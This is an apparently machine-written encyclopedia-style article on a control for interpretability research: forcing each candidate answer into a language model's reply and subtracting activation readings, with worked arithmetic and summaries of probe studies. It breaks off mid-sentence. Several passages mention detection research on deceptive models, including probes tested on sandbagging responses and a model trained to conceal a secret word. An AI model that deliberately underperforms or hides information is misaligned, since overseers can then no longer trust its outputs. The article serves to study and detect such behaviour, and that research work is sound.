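# Forcing Each Candidate Answer and Comparing the Results: A Control for Activation Readouts in Language Models

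## Activation readouts, sampled answers and forced answers

Forcing each candidate answer is an experimental control for research that reads the internal states of language models. Researchers often want to find out what a model represents about a question, apart from the answer it gives. They can record the numbers the model computes as it answers, but that record covers only the answer it happened to give. With the control, they write "Yes" into the model's reply and record the numbers, then replace it with "No", record them again, and compare the two records. The practice has no single founding paper and grew out of work on classifiers for internal states, scoring answers by their likelihood, and information that models encode but don't express in their outputs.

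### How a prompt becomes a probability

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an *activation*, for each token. The models in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) range from Llama 3.2 1B, with 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation, to LLaMA-2 13B, with 40 layers and 5,120.

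Each layer starts from the activations of the layer below and adds to them. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, write the step as

$$u = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)}, \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u + \mathrm{MLP}(u),$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation after layer $\ell$, $a^{(\ell)}$ is what the attention mechanism brings in from other tokens, and the MLP is a small network that works on each token by itself.

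Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that attention lets the state at each position draw on all earlier positions but no later ones, and that the answer comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. Anything the model has computed about a question must reach that last position before it can affect the next word. It also follows that adding text at the end of a prompt leaves every earlier activation unchanged.

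At the last position the model converts the final activation into one score $z$ for each token in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

A prompt asks "Are cats mammals?" and requests a Yes or No answer. If "Yes" scores 5 and "No" scores 3, the model makes "Yes" $e^2$ (about 7.4) times as likely as "No", regardless of the other tokens' scores.

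### Readouts and probes

An *activation readout* is any rule that turns activations into a score or a description. Much of the work on forced answers uses one kind, the *probe*, a small classifier that researchers fit to activations so as to predict a label such as true or false. A linear probe does very little arithmetic. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), which credits the technique to Alain and Bengio, defines it by a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$:

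$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b).$$

The dot product $w^{\top}h$ multiplies each number in the activation by its own weight and adds up the results. Adding the bias gives a total, which the function $\sigma$ maps to an output between 0 and 1. The probe's label is "true" when the output exceeds 0.5, which happens exactly when the total is above zero. For a toy activation (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and a bias of 0.2, the total is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The output is about 0.67, so the label is "true".

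Fitting a probe means choosing its weights so that its outputs match known labels on one set of examples. The probe is then tested on examples that were not used for fitting. The experiments in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) use 70% of each dataset for fitting and 30% for testing. They also subtract the average activation and omit the bias, so the probe is simply a direction in activation space, and it classifies a statement as true or false by which side the statement's activation falls on. Fitting and testing the probe do not change the language model.

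A probe that passes its test establishes that a weighted sum of that layer's activations recovers the label, but accuracy alone can't tell us whether the model uses that sum.

### Generating an answer and supplying one

According to Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, the text so far determines the model's state, the state determines the scores, a selection rule picks one token, and that token joins the text the model reads at the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token in proportion to the probabilities, so at odds of 7.4 to 1 the model would still answer "No" to the question about cats in about 12 of every 100 draws that land on either word. A *sampled answer* is one the model generates under either rule, rather than one the researcher chooses.

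*Teacher forcing* means supplying a token instead of letting the model choose it. The technique comes from training recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and feed their own output back in. Williams and Zipser (1989) named it in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* and remarked that it was already in frequent use. In a passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*, they replace a unit's actual output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", in later computation. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a translation model learning to produce the French sentence "Ils regardent." To predict "regardent", the model receives "Ils" as input, regardless of which word it predicted there.

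A drawback of training a network on observed values is that it runs on its own predictions once in use, and its internal behaviour may then differ from its behaviour in training. Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016) proposed a training method in *Professor Forcing* to bring the two closer together.

Researchers who study finished models use teacher forcing without the training. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in evaluation. The researchers join a question to an answer of their choosing and run the model once over the whole text. The model computes a probability for each token of the answer, given everything before it, and generates nothing. A *candidate* is an answer that a researcher supplies for comparison, and a *forced answer* is a candidate placed in the model's reply. The word "teacher" is slightly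 misleading here, since half of the candidates in a typical experiment are false.

A researcher can also supply the opening of a reply without supplying the answer. A neutral opening such as "The answer is" is an *answer stem*. It fixes the opening words and the position of the answer, but the model still generates the "Yes" or "No". Ding and Zhang get much the same effect by ending a prompt with "Answer (Yes or No):", and *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* does so with "Answer:".

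### One question in three set-ups

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses the example question "Are cats mammals?", which is simple enough to show what a researcher can measure with each arrangement.

| Set-up | Text the model processes | What the researcher can measure |
|---|---|---|
| The model answers | The question, then whatever the model generates | The sampled answer; how often each answer comes up over repeated draws; the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before selection; activations on the question and on the answer given |
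| The researcher supplies "Yes" | The question, then "Yes" | The probability of "Yes" in that place; activations on "Yes" and on any text after it |
| The researcher supplies "No" | The question, then "No" | The probability of "No" in that place; activations on "No" and on any text after it |

If the model answers "Yes" every time, the first set-up yields no activation for "No", so the researcher has nothing to compare the "Yes" reading with. Forcing each answer in turn provides both readings. The two inputs form a *contrast pair*, meaning that they share the question and differ only in the answer attached to it. Burns and colleagues built such pairs from ten datasets, using "Positive" and "Negative" instead of "Yes" and "No" for judging the sentiment of reviews. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, learns a direction for truth from the pairs without labels.

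All three set-ups perform the same computation up to the end of the question, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If the answers are single tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", their probabilities are already available at that point, without forcing either one. Forcing an answer adds the activation on the answer token, which is the first place where the model has combined the question with that particular answer. For longer answers, forcing is also needed to get the probabilities, because the probability of each later token depends on the answer tokens before it.

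Marín runs nearly this design on 300 factual queries under the name "forced-completion probing". Each query is run with the correct token appended, with an incorrect token appended, and alone as a baseline. This holds the query constant, but Marín warns that a forced continuation is not free generation. The state after a wrong token might reflect the model's rejection of a false claim, or merely its adjustment to a word it did not generate. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) forces answers to multiple-choice questions by setting the model's reply to a candidate letter, so that every question has both correct and incorrect responses and the model generates none of them.

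### Saying, preferring and representing

A researcher can use these measurements to find which answer the model would give if it generated freely, which of the supplied answers it gives a higher probability, and which answer a readout of its activations marks as correct. These are the answers the model *says*, *prefers* and *represents*. "Prefers" does not imply that the model wants or believes anything. The three answers probably agree on the question about cats, but on harder questions any one can differ from the other two, or all three can differ.

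Random sampling alone can make a model give an answer other than the one it scores highest. Shkolnikov showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, factual records such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether the log held more than five. The models could give a false answer even when "Yes", the true one, had the higher score. The sampling rule often discards improbable tokens before the draw, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one response in five was false.

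Greedy decoding would remove that discrepancy, but not the one Liu and colleagues report. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 2,000 factual questions in its own words and used a second model to judge whether each reply agreed with the reference answer. In 49% of cases the reply did not agree, and the model never generated the reference answer word for word in these cases. Yet when they supplied the reference answer and one alternative, the model gave the reference the higher likelihood in 81.2% of the same cases. This comparison ranks only two candidates, and the model may have ranked a third answer above both. A low *option mass*, the total probability on the permitted answers, is a warning of this. Liu and colleagues add that part of an answer's likelihood can come from its fluency, regardless of the question.

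Answer probabilities also depend on factors other than correctness. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, where "The coin landed on Heads" and "Heads" report the same event but differ in probability because of how people tend to phrase things. A model's preference between candidates is therefore an uncertain guide to what its activations represent. The diagrams in *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) show preference and activations separately, comparing a truthful answer with a sycophantic one, which tells users what they want to hear. Each dot's position represents the activation, and its size represents the average log-probability per token under teacher forcing.

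The two measures can give different results for the same computation. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines models that do their intermediate reasoning in activations instead of written words. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the teacher-forced probabilities strongly favoured one answer from the early steps onwards. A probe found support for both answers until the last step, where that support fell away. Anyone who had only the teacher-forced probabilities would have concluded that the model settled on an answer early.

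The widest gap is the one Ding and Zhang found between activations and answers. They used 80 questions about invented worlds where the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense (for example, smoking prevents lung cancer). In eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the prompt with at least 0.969 accuracy, while the models' own Yes/No choices scored between 0.350 and 0.525. Ding and Zhang compared the probabilities of the two words, so the choices are strictly preferences. When they also tried free generation in one 7-billion-parameter model, the share of "Yes" answers changed by no more than two percentage points.

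The probe's figure should be discounted somewhat. Control probes that Ding and Zhang trained on arbitrary labels still reached 0.64 to 0.69, and a probe fitted to one phrasing of the questions averaged only 0.672 on other phrasings. Shifting an activation along the probe's direction did not reliably change the answer, though with 80 items the experiment could have missed a small effect. The gap remains large even so, but the experiment does not support the stronger claim that the model knows the answer and cannot say it.

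It is unclear what a probe for truth detects. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that earlier work found in activations as consistency with the majority of the training data, and notes that a model's predictions sometimes disagree with it. Laubrock's experiments suggest that this disagreement depends heavily on training. For statements with and without negation, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, including several base models (models not yet trained as assistants) whose answers did not use it. Assistant training fixed those answers. When the same models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, assistant training made their answers worse on average, although probes could still distinguish the two kinds of text.

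## Why one sampled answer may not discriminate, and what a second forced answer adds

Two of the models that Ding and Zhang tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, preferred "Yes" on all 80 questions about invented worlds. "Yes" was correct for 38 of them, so both models scored 0.475. A researcher who let either model choose between the two words and recorded the activation on each answer would have collected 80 activations on "Yes" and none on "No".

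The constant answer can also be "No". The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model chose "Yes" on only 19% of the same questions, and *RBCorr* (2026) reports a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no datasets across the models it covers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that the direction of the lean depends on the model, and that current models, including reasoning models, can still lean heavily one way.

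### Splitting a reading into parts

Suppose a readout gives one number, $r(i,a)$, for item $i$ with answer $a$. Four parts can account for it:

$$r(i,a) = m + u_i + w_a + f(i,a).$$

Here $m$ is a level common to all readings. The item effect $u_i$ comes from the question regardless of the answer, for example from its topic or length. The answer-word effect $w_a$ is what "yes" or "no" adds to the reading on any question. The match effect $f(i,a)$, which researchers are looking for, depends on whether the answer fits the item. The equation only labels the parts of a reading and is not a published model of what language models compute.

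A model that answers "yes" to everything gives one reading per item:

$$r(i,\text{yes}) = (m + w_{\text{yes}}) + u_i + f(i,\text{yes}).$$

The part in brackets is the same for every item. The other two parts vary, and the readings contain only their sum.

Suppose we have four items, where A and C are true and B and D are false. Let $m$ be 0. Answering "yes" adds 3 and answering "no" adds 0. An answer that fits the item adds 1, and one that doesn't subtracts 1.

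| Item | Item effect | "Yes" reading | Forced "no" reading | Difference | Difference minus the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0 | 4 | −1 | 5 | +2 |
| B (false) | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| C (true) | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | +2 |
| D (false) | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 | −2 |

The "yes" readings are 1 for A and B and 2 for C and D, so they don't separate true from false. Item effects of 1, 1, 2 and 2 with no match effect would produce the same readings. The forced "no" readings distinguish these two explanations because they are −1, 3, 0 and 4, whereas without a match effect they would also be 1, 1, 2 and 2.

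Subtracting the "no" reading from the "yes" reading removes $m$ and the item effect:

$$r(i,\text{yes}) - r(i,\text{no}) = (w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}) + f(i,\text{yes}) - f(i,\text{no}).$$

Two differences remain. The difference between the two words is 3 for every item, and the difference in match is +2 for a true item and −2 for a false one. The mean difference is also 3, so subtracting it leaves only the difference in match.

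The problem remains even if the model answers every item correctly. It would say "yes" to A and C, giving readings of 4 and 5, and "no" to B and D, giving readings of 3 and 4. The true items now average one point more than the false ones. But the match effect is +1 throughout because every answer is correct, so the whole gap comes from the answer words and the item effects. A probe fitted to such readings could score well by detecting which word the model had just produced.

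In the example, the item effects hide the match effect completely. In real data, they would more likely hide only part of it or correlate with truth by chance. If the true statements in a dataset happened to concern better-known subjects, the "yes" readings might separate true statements from false ones even without a match effect.

### What the subtraction assumes

The first assumption is that the effects are additive, so "yes" shifts every item by the same amount. If "yes" added 3 to A and C but 7 to B and D, perhaps because those questions were longer, all four differences would be 5 and the signal would vanish.

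A study of model outputs gives a concrete case where the effect of a word does vary between items. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about moral dilemmas, sometimes whether they approved of a course of action and sometimes whether they opposed it. Let $p_+$ be the probability of endorsing the course when "yes" endorses it, and $p_-$ the probability when "no" does. Then

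$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-,$$

where $z$ estimates the model's stance and $b$ the pull of the answer word. Forcing keeps the question and changes the answer, whereas Huang changes the question, but both designs use a reversal to separate an opinion from a habit.

Huang found that $b$ was large on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided and nearly zero where it was decided. A probability cannot go above 1 or below 0, so a constant push in log-odds changes it less near either end. A push of one unit in each direction moves an undecided model between probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, but it moves a model already at log-odds of 4 only between 0.95 and 0.99. The effects add on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. A readout that squeezes its output between 0 and 1, as a probe does in its last step, has the same problem, so it is safer to subtract the totals before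 that step.

Huang also found a bias that reversing the question cannot reveal. In a yes-or-no format, the word "yes" always expresses the affirmative verdict, so a bias towards the word cannot be distinguished from a bias towards the verdict. Huang measured the bias towards the verdict separately by replacing the words with neutral labels and varying what each label meant. For GPT-5.6-Luna with no reasoning, it was +0.42 on a scale from −1 to +1. Comparing reversed questions had given −0.08, which could be mistaken for no bias. In a forced pair, subtracting the mean difference would remove both biases if each were the same for every item, but it would not show how much each contributed.

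The mean also has to come from a reasonable mix of true and false items. If every item were true, all the differences would be 5, and subtracting the mean would leave 0 for each. With nine true items and one false one, the mean would be 4.6, leaving +0.4 for each true item and −3.6 for the false one. The true items would still rank above the false one, but a little noise could push a true item below zero.

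The subtraction doesn't determine which sign means "true". In the example, a fitting answer raised the reading. If the readout responded to surprise instead, an unfitting answer might raise it, and the same four items would come out as −2, +2, −2 and +2. The label-free variant in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) has the same ambiguity. It subtracts each question's average over several options and takes the direction in which the remainders vary most, but the opposite direction fits equally well. A few items with known answers can determine the sign, but only if the same sign means "true" for every item.

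It may not. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted the closest published relative of the bookkeeping above. They worked with single statements, about half of them negated with "not", and approximated the activation of each one as

$$\boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,(\mathbf{t}_G + p\,\mathbf{t}_P).$$

The vector $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation of the statement's dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Along $\mathbf{t}_G$, a true statement scored above a false one in 98% of random pairings, whether or not the statements were negated. Along $\mathbf{t}_P$, true statements scored higher than false ones if they were affirmative and lower if they were negated. A readout that mostly followed $\mathbf{t}_P$ would reverse its sign between affirmative and negated statements,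 and no single correction would work for both. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, the direction that depends on negation accounted for about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7, compared with about 0.1 for the general direction. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more.

Even when its sign is stable, the match effect is only the difference between a fitting and an unfitting answer. It could reflect truth or something that usually accompanies truth, such as how expected the word is in that position.

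### Drawing more samples

For one-word answers, sampling repeatedly until both answers appear gains nothing over forcing each one. The same text always produces the same activation, so every sampled "Yes" gives the same reading. If "No" does appear, it gives the same reading that forcing "No" would have given in a single run.

Resampling may never produce the other answer. If the logit for "Yes" is 10 points higher than the logit for "No", the odds are about 22,000 to 1, and a thousand samples would miss "No" about 96% of the time. Resampling also yields both answers mainly for questions on which the model is uncertain, which biases the set of questions a researcher can compare.

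The same thing happens with open questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. On 56% of the questions every answer was wrong, and on 9% a probe ranked the correct answer above all the others even though the model had never generated it.

Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared resampling with forced candidates. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, and theirs had to name a secret word that the other model had learned to conceal. When none of 20 sampled answers contained the word, scoring all 20 candidate words still identified it about one time in four, compared with one in twenty for guessing. Unlike resampling, scoring requires a list of candidates that includes the right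 one.

Repeated sampling also does not remove a consistent bias. Huang cites earlier work in which models consistently answered "yes" both to approving and to opposing the same action, or "no" to both, across repeated generations. In one of Ding and Zhang's formats, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model said "Yes" on 11% of items. After it saw worked examples and reasoned before answering, the figure was 79%, and combining several such attempts raised it only to 83%. In the 14-billion-parameter model, reasoning once gave 74%, and combining attempts lowered this to 69%. Ding and Zhang attribute the gains to a rule supplied by the worked examples, so the gains are weak evidence for resampling.

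### Reading before the answer

A researcher can also read the activation at the end of the question, before any answer. This removes the answer-word effect, but it also removes the comparison between a fitting and an unfitting answer, leaving only $m + u_i$. The reading can still be informative if the model has worked out the answer by that point, because the answer is then part of the item effect. Separating that result from topic, length and wording usually takes labelled examples.

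In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes at this point to predict whether the model's coming answer would be correct. Probes fitted on general trivia also worked on other sets of factual questions, and they predicted success better than the models' stated confidence. But whether the model will answer correctly is a different label from which answer is correct. The two labels coincide for a model that always says "yes", since it is right exactly on the true items. If a model never errs, the first label is the same for every item and contains no information about the second.

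A probe can also track something other than its label. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe trained to predict a response's final option before the response states it, in a model that runs the same layers several times (a "looped" model). On 155 wrong responses, the probe predicted the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model gave only 17.4% of the time. This is probably because most training responses were correct, so the option given and the correct option were usually the same.

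Long reasoning makes early readings harder to use. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on a 20-billion-parameter model set to reason at length ranked a success above a failure in 64% of pairings, where chance is 50%. A small nonlinear network reached 76%, so the activations held some information that a linear probe could not recover.

### A probe that needed no forced answer

Ding and Zhang's experiment, which they call "Causal Tongue-Tie", shows how well an early reading can work. Their questions come from CLadder, a benchmark of short stories that state or imply causal facts. For each story, they asked whether one thing causes another, and then asked the same question with cause and effect swapped. They fitted a linear probe to the activation on the last token of the prompt, using only stories that agree with common sense. Then they froze the probe and tested it on stories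 that contradict common sense.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the probe at layer 8 reached 0.994 accuracy, while the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" on the same run had an accuracy of 0.500. For the DeepSeek model that always preferred "Yes", the figures were 0.975 and 0.475. Ding and Zhang describe two ways of choosing the layer, one of which used accuracy on the test stories. This hardly affects the Qwen result, because layer 16 also scored 0.994. Passing the intermediate activations through the model's own final step gave at most 0.583 accuracy in any model, so the probe was using information that this step did not turn into the right word.

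The main doubt is about the labels. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the correct answer was partly tied to the question's format, so a probe could have scored well by detecting which way round the question was. Layer 8 is also early enough that the warning about surface features in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* is relevant, although layer numbers don't correspond exactly between models. For a stricter test, Ding and Zhang wrote six families of 24 items that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probe and the model's own answers were both right on every item, so this test supports the probe but doesn't reproduce the gap between them.

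Accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter model also varied with the answer format. It was 0.263 for a plain Yes/No question about cause, 0.588 and 0.713 for two formats that showed the relation as an arrow, and 0.988 for a choice between two arrows labelled A and B. This suggests that the model could express the right direction in a suitable format. In a second comparison, accuracy was about 0.19 for Yes/No, 0.325 for True/False, 0.288 for the Chinese equivalents of "yes" and "no", and about 0.375 for a choice between "A. Yes" and "B. No" written out as sentences.

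The second comparison is flawed because the correct answer was always the first option, so accuracy was the share of first options chosen. A model biased towards "No" would score badly even if it could reason well about causes. In the arrow format, A was also always correct in the items that Ding and Zhang analysed token by token, so a preference for A could have raised the score. Such a preference can't be the whole explanation, since the same model mostly rejected A when A meant "Yes".

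The probe achieved its result without forced answers because the model had computed something close to the answer by the end of the question, and labelled stories were available for fitting. An activation contains thousands of numbers, so a fitted probe can weight them in a way that cancels most item effects. A single fixed reading, like the one in the worked example, cannot do this. However, the probe's weighting carried over poorly to other phrasings. In a forced pair, the question's wording is the same for both readings, so its direct contribution cancels before any fitting.

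## Forcing each candidate and choosing where to read

The question's effect cancels only if both runs contain the same tokens up to the answer and the researcher reads them at comparable places. The procedure for the question about cats has six steps.

1. Put the question into the model's chat template, the fixed arrangement of markers that separates the user's turn from the model's, and stop where the reply begins. If the design uses an answer stem, add it here.
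2. Append "Yes" to one copy of this text and "No" to another. To read from a token after the answer, append the same token to both, for example a full stop.
3. Split both texts into tokens and compare the two lists. They should differ only in the candidate.
4. Run the model once on each text, without generating anything.
5. Record the activation at the chosen position and layer in each run.
6. Subtract the "No" activation from the "Yes" activation, in that order for every item.

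The result for item $i$ at layer $\ell$ is

$$d_i^{(\ell)} = h_{i,\text{yes}}^{(\ell)} - h_{i,\text{no}}^{(\ell)}.$$

A linear probe gives the same result whether the researcher subtracts before or after taking the dot product, because $w^{\top}(h_{\text{yes}} - h_{\text{no}}) = w^{\top}h_{\text{yes}} - w^{\top}h_{\text{no}}$. With three or more candidates, the researcher subtracts the item's average activation over all candidates from each candidate's activation.

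The template in step 1 clearly matters when a model generates its own answers. When Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, joined instructions and questions as plain text, three instruction-tuned models continued the text like a document instead of answering. Using each model's own template fixed this. The template seems to matter less for forced answers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used plain text in the form "Q: … A: …" with no template, and their probes still separated true answers from false ones very well. But if the aim is to learn about a model as people use it, a reading taken without the template comes from a different situation.

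Models that reason before they answer pose the same problem. When Sadeghi and Becker asked Qwen3.5-9B for a short answer, it sometimes started a block of reasoning instead. In those cases, forcing "Yes" puts an answer where the model would have begun reasoning.

Step 3 catches errors that are invisible in the text. Many tokenisers have one token for "Yes" and another for "Yes" with a space in front. If the prompt ends in a space, the tokeniser may merge that space into the candidate, which removes the prompt's last token and shifts every later position by one. Tokenising the prompt and candidate separately and joining the lists guarantees an identical prompt, but it can produce a sequence that the tokeniser would never produce from the full text.

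### Where the runs can differ

Because attention reaches only backwards, a prompt of $n$ tokens has the same activations in both runs:

$$h_{t,\text{yes}}^{(\ell)} = h_{t,\text{no}}^{(\ell)} \quad \text{for every layer } \ell \text{ and every position } t \le n.$$

The activations in the two forced runs can therefore differ only from the candidate onward. Subtracting them at the last token of the prompt will give zero, whatever the model has computed about cats.

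That zero is a useful check on the code. A value larger than rounding error means that the prompts do not match or that the reading comes from the wrong position. Padding often causes the second fault. Software that processes several texts in a batch pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens, and a rule such as "take the last position" may then select a dummy token.

If the researcher averages activations over the whole text, the identical prompt may not fully cancel when one candidate's average is subtracted from the other's. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens, one candidate has 1 token and the other has 5. The prompt makes up 20/21 of the first average and 20/25 of the second, so about 15% of the prompt's mean activation remains after the subtraction and looks like a difference between the answers. Candidates of equal length avoid this, but the 20 identical tokens still dilute the difference.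 The average should therefore cover only the candidate's tokens.

### Read positions

For single-token candidates such as "Yes" and "No", activations can be read either at the candidate itself or at a shared token after it. Longer candidates offer more positions to read from.

| Read position | What can differ between the runs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate token | The first token and its relation to the question | The rest of the candidate has no effect yet; the difference is zero if both candidates start with the same token |
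| Last candidate token | The whole candidate and its relation to the question | The two final tokens are usually different words |
| Mean over the candidate | The same, spread over all its tokens | Length and filler words change the average |
| Shared token after the candidate | Whatever attention brings forward from the candidate | The signal may be weaker, and wording can still affect it |

Each token's activation starts as a fixed vector that the model looks up at the embedding layer. "Yes" and "No" have different starting vectors, so a reading on the candidate differs between the runs before the model has processed the question. Later layers add to these vectors, but some of the original difference usually persists and is one source of the answer-word effect.

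A full stop placed after the candidate starts with the same vector in both runs, so any difference there must have come through attention. This is an improvement, but attention can carry forward the word's identity just as well as its fit with the question, so the answer-word effect may return in a later layer.

Punctuation seems to matter little. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, prompts ending in a full stop and prompts ending in a colon gave very similar truth directions, especially in the later layers. Removing the word "Answer" changed the directions more. These prompts asked about statements and contained no forced answer, so they are only indirect evidence for forced pairs.

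Sadeghi and Becker compared several positions for reading activations, using supplied answers. They paired 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, with their listed true and false answers, making 5,882 question-answer pairs. They used separate questions for fitting and testing. Their score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true answer ranks above a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is chance.

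| Model | Last token | Change with mean over the answer | Change with highest-scoring token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.957 | −0.016 | −0.051 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.957 | −0.007 | −0.092 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.013 | −0.101 |

Averaging scored only slightly lower than the last token, and in Qwen the difference was not statistically significant. Taking the highest-scoring token did worse, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Sadeghi and Becker fitted the direction on last tokens and then applied it to all the others. When the label was the sentiment of a review instead of the truth of an answer, averaging scored slightly higher than the last token in all three models, but not significantly. Sadeghi and Becker suggest that sentiment is spread through a review, whereas the evidence for truth is concentrated at the end of an answer.

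*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* also got its best results from the last token, though its answer options were in the prompt. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) chose the average instead, after comparing the last token, the average and all tokens in Llama-3.3-70B to find a probe that would work across different kinds of truthfulness. However, the comparison covered only five layers, selected for their performance with averaging, which may have biased the result toward the average. The last token is probably a sensible default for short factual answers, but its advantage over the average is small.

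The choice of layer also matters, mostly if the researcher reads too early. An eighth of the way through the three models, Sadeghi and Becker's probes scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on truthfulness. From three-eighths of the depth onwards, each model's score varied by no more than 0.04.

Singh found that probes predicted whether an answer was correct better at the last answer token than at the last prompt token in all six comparisons. The models answered questions in English, Hindi or a mixture of the two, and Singh then ran each model over its own answer with teacher forcing. Probes fitted on English or Hindi were tested on the mixed-language answers, where their AUROC was 0.876 to 0.953 at the last prompt token and 0.924 to 0.991 at the last answer token. However, one model got fewer than 1% of the mixed-language questions right, so its scores depend on a handful of correct answers. Each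 question also had only the model's own answer, so there was no other candidate's reading to subtract.

### Candidates of several tokens

"Mount Everest" and "Mount Kilimanjaro" begin with the same word. If "Mount" is a single token, its activations are identical in both runs, for the same reason that the prompt's are. "911" and "999" also share their first token if the tokeniser splits numbers into digits. The earliest useful position is the first token where the candidates differ, though a longer name may still be incomplete there.

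Reading at the last token solves that problem but leaves a difference in length. If true candidates tend to be longer than false ones, a probe can score well by detecting how much text came before the reading. Reading at a shared full stop does not help, because the full stop still follows a longer text in one run. It is better to choose candidates with the same number of tokens, or at least to make sure that length does not predict the label. Option letters have equal length, but the content of each answer is in the prompt, and the reading depends on how the model connects a letter with its option.

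When a reply is long, the experimenter must decide which token contains the answer. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, use the example of a reply that begins "It is Columbia" and goes on to describe the city. They read the activation on "Columbia", following earlier work that found the strongest signal at this position.

When a model writes its own answer, researchers have to find the answer token in the output. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this search by reading the last token of the first sentence, since the answer has often appeared by then. *The First Token Knows* (2026) skips spaces, punctuation and introductory words such as "Answer" to reach the first token with content. It uses that token's probabilities, but the same rule would work for activations. When researchers force an answer, they can mark the token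 in advance because they wrote the text.

Even at the right token, a readout may reveal little about how the answer relates to the question. Luo and colleagues fitted probes to detect false answers in 12 models, then ran the answers again without their questions. The probe's output changed a great deal for some answers but hardly at all for others, so for those it must have depended on the answer text alone. Subtracting one run in a forced pair from the other does not remove this dependence, because the answer text is what differs between them. Running each candidate without its question would show how much of the difference remains.

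An average over several tokens is easiest to interpret when the words are the same in both runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore varies the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation) rather than the answer. The model first generates a response under a neutral system prompt. The researchers then force that same response under two other system prompts, average the activations over it in each run, and subtract one average from the other. Because the response's wording and length are identical in both runs, the difference comes from the instructions. This design can measure the effect of telling the model who is speaking, but it cannot compare candidate answers.

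When the words do differ, the averaging rule can change the direction of a result. A small blog experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fitted deception probes to 287 role-playing responses and tested them on 912 responses from evaluations of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). With activations averaged over the whole response, replacing each response with a fixed one-sentence answer raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.428. With activations averaged over only the final four tokens, the same replacement lowered it from 0.577 to 0.385. This is limited evidence because the experiment covers one model and one replacement sentence, each averaging rule had its own probe, and the replacement removed the reasoning along with the original format.

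### Marín's forced completions

Marín ran 300 queries with and without forced answers, 100 each from transport, medicine and finance. The answers to 182 of them depend on a specialised fact, such as that someone who needs an ambulance in the US should dial 911, not 999. Another 66 have a correct answer that takes less specialised knowledge, and the remaining 52 are neutral, meaning that no factual knowledge separates the two answers. The first version of the paper, from February 2026, covers four models, and the July revision covers seven.

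At each layer, Marín subtracts the activation for the query alone from the activation with an answer added:

$$d_{\ell}^{+} = h_{\ell}^{+} - h_{\ell}^{q}, \qquad d_{\ell}^{-} = h_{\ell}^{-} - h_{\ell}^{q},$$

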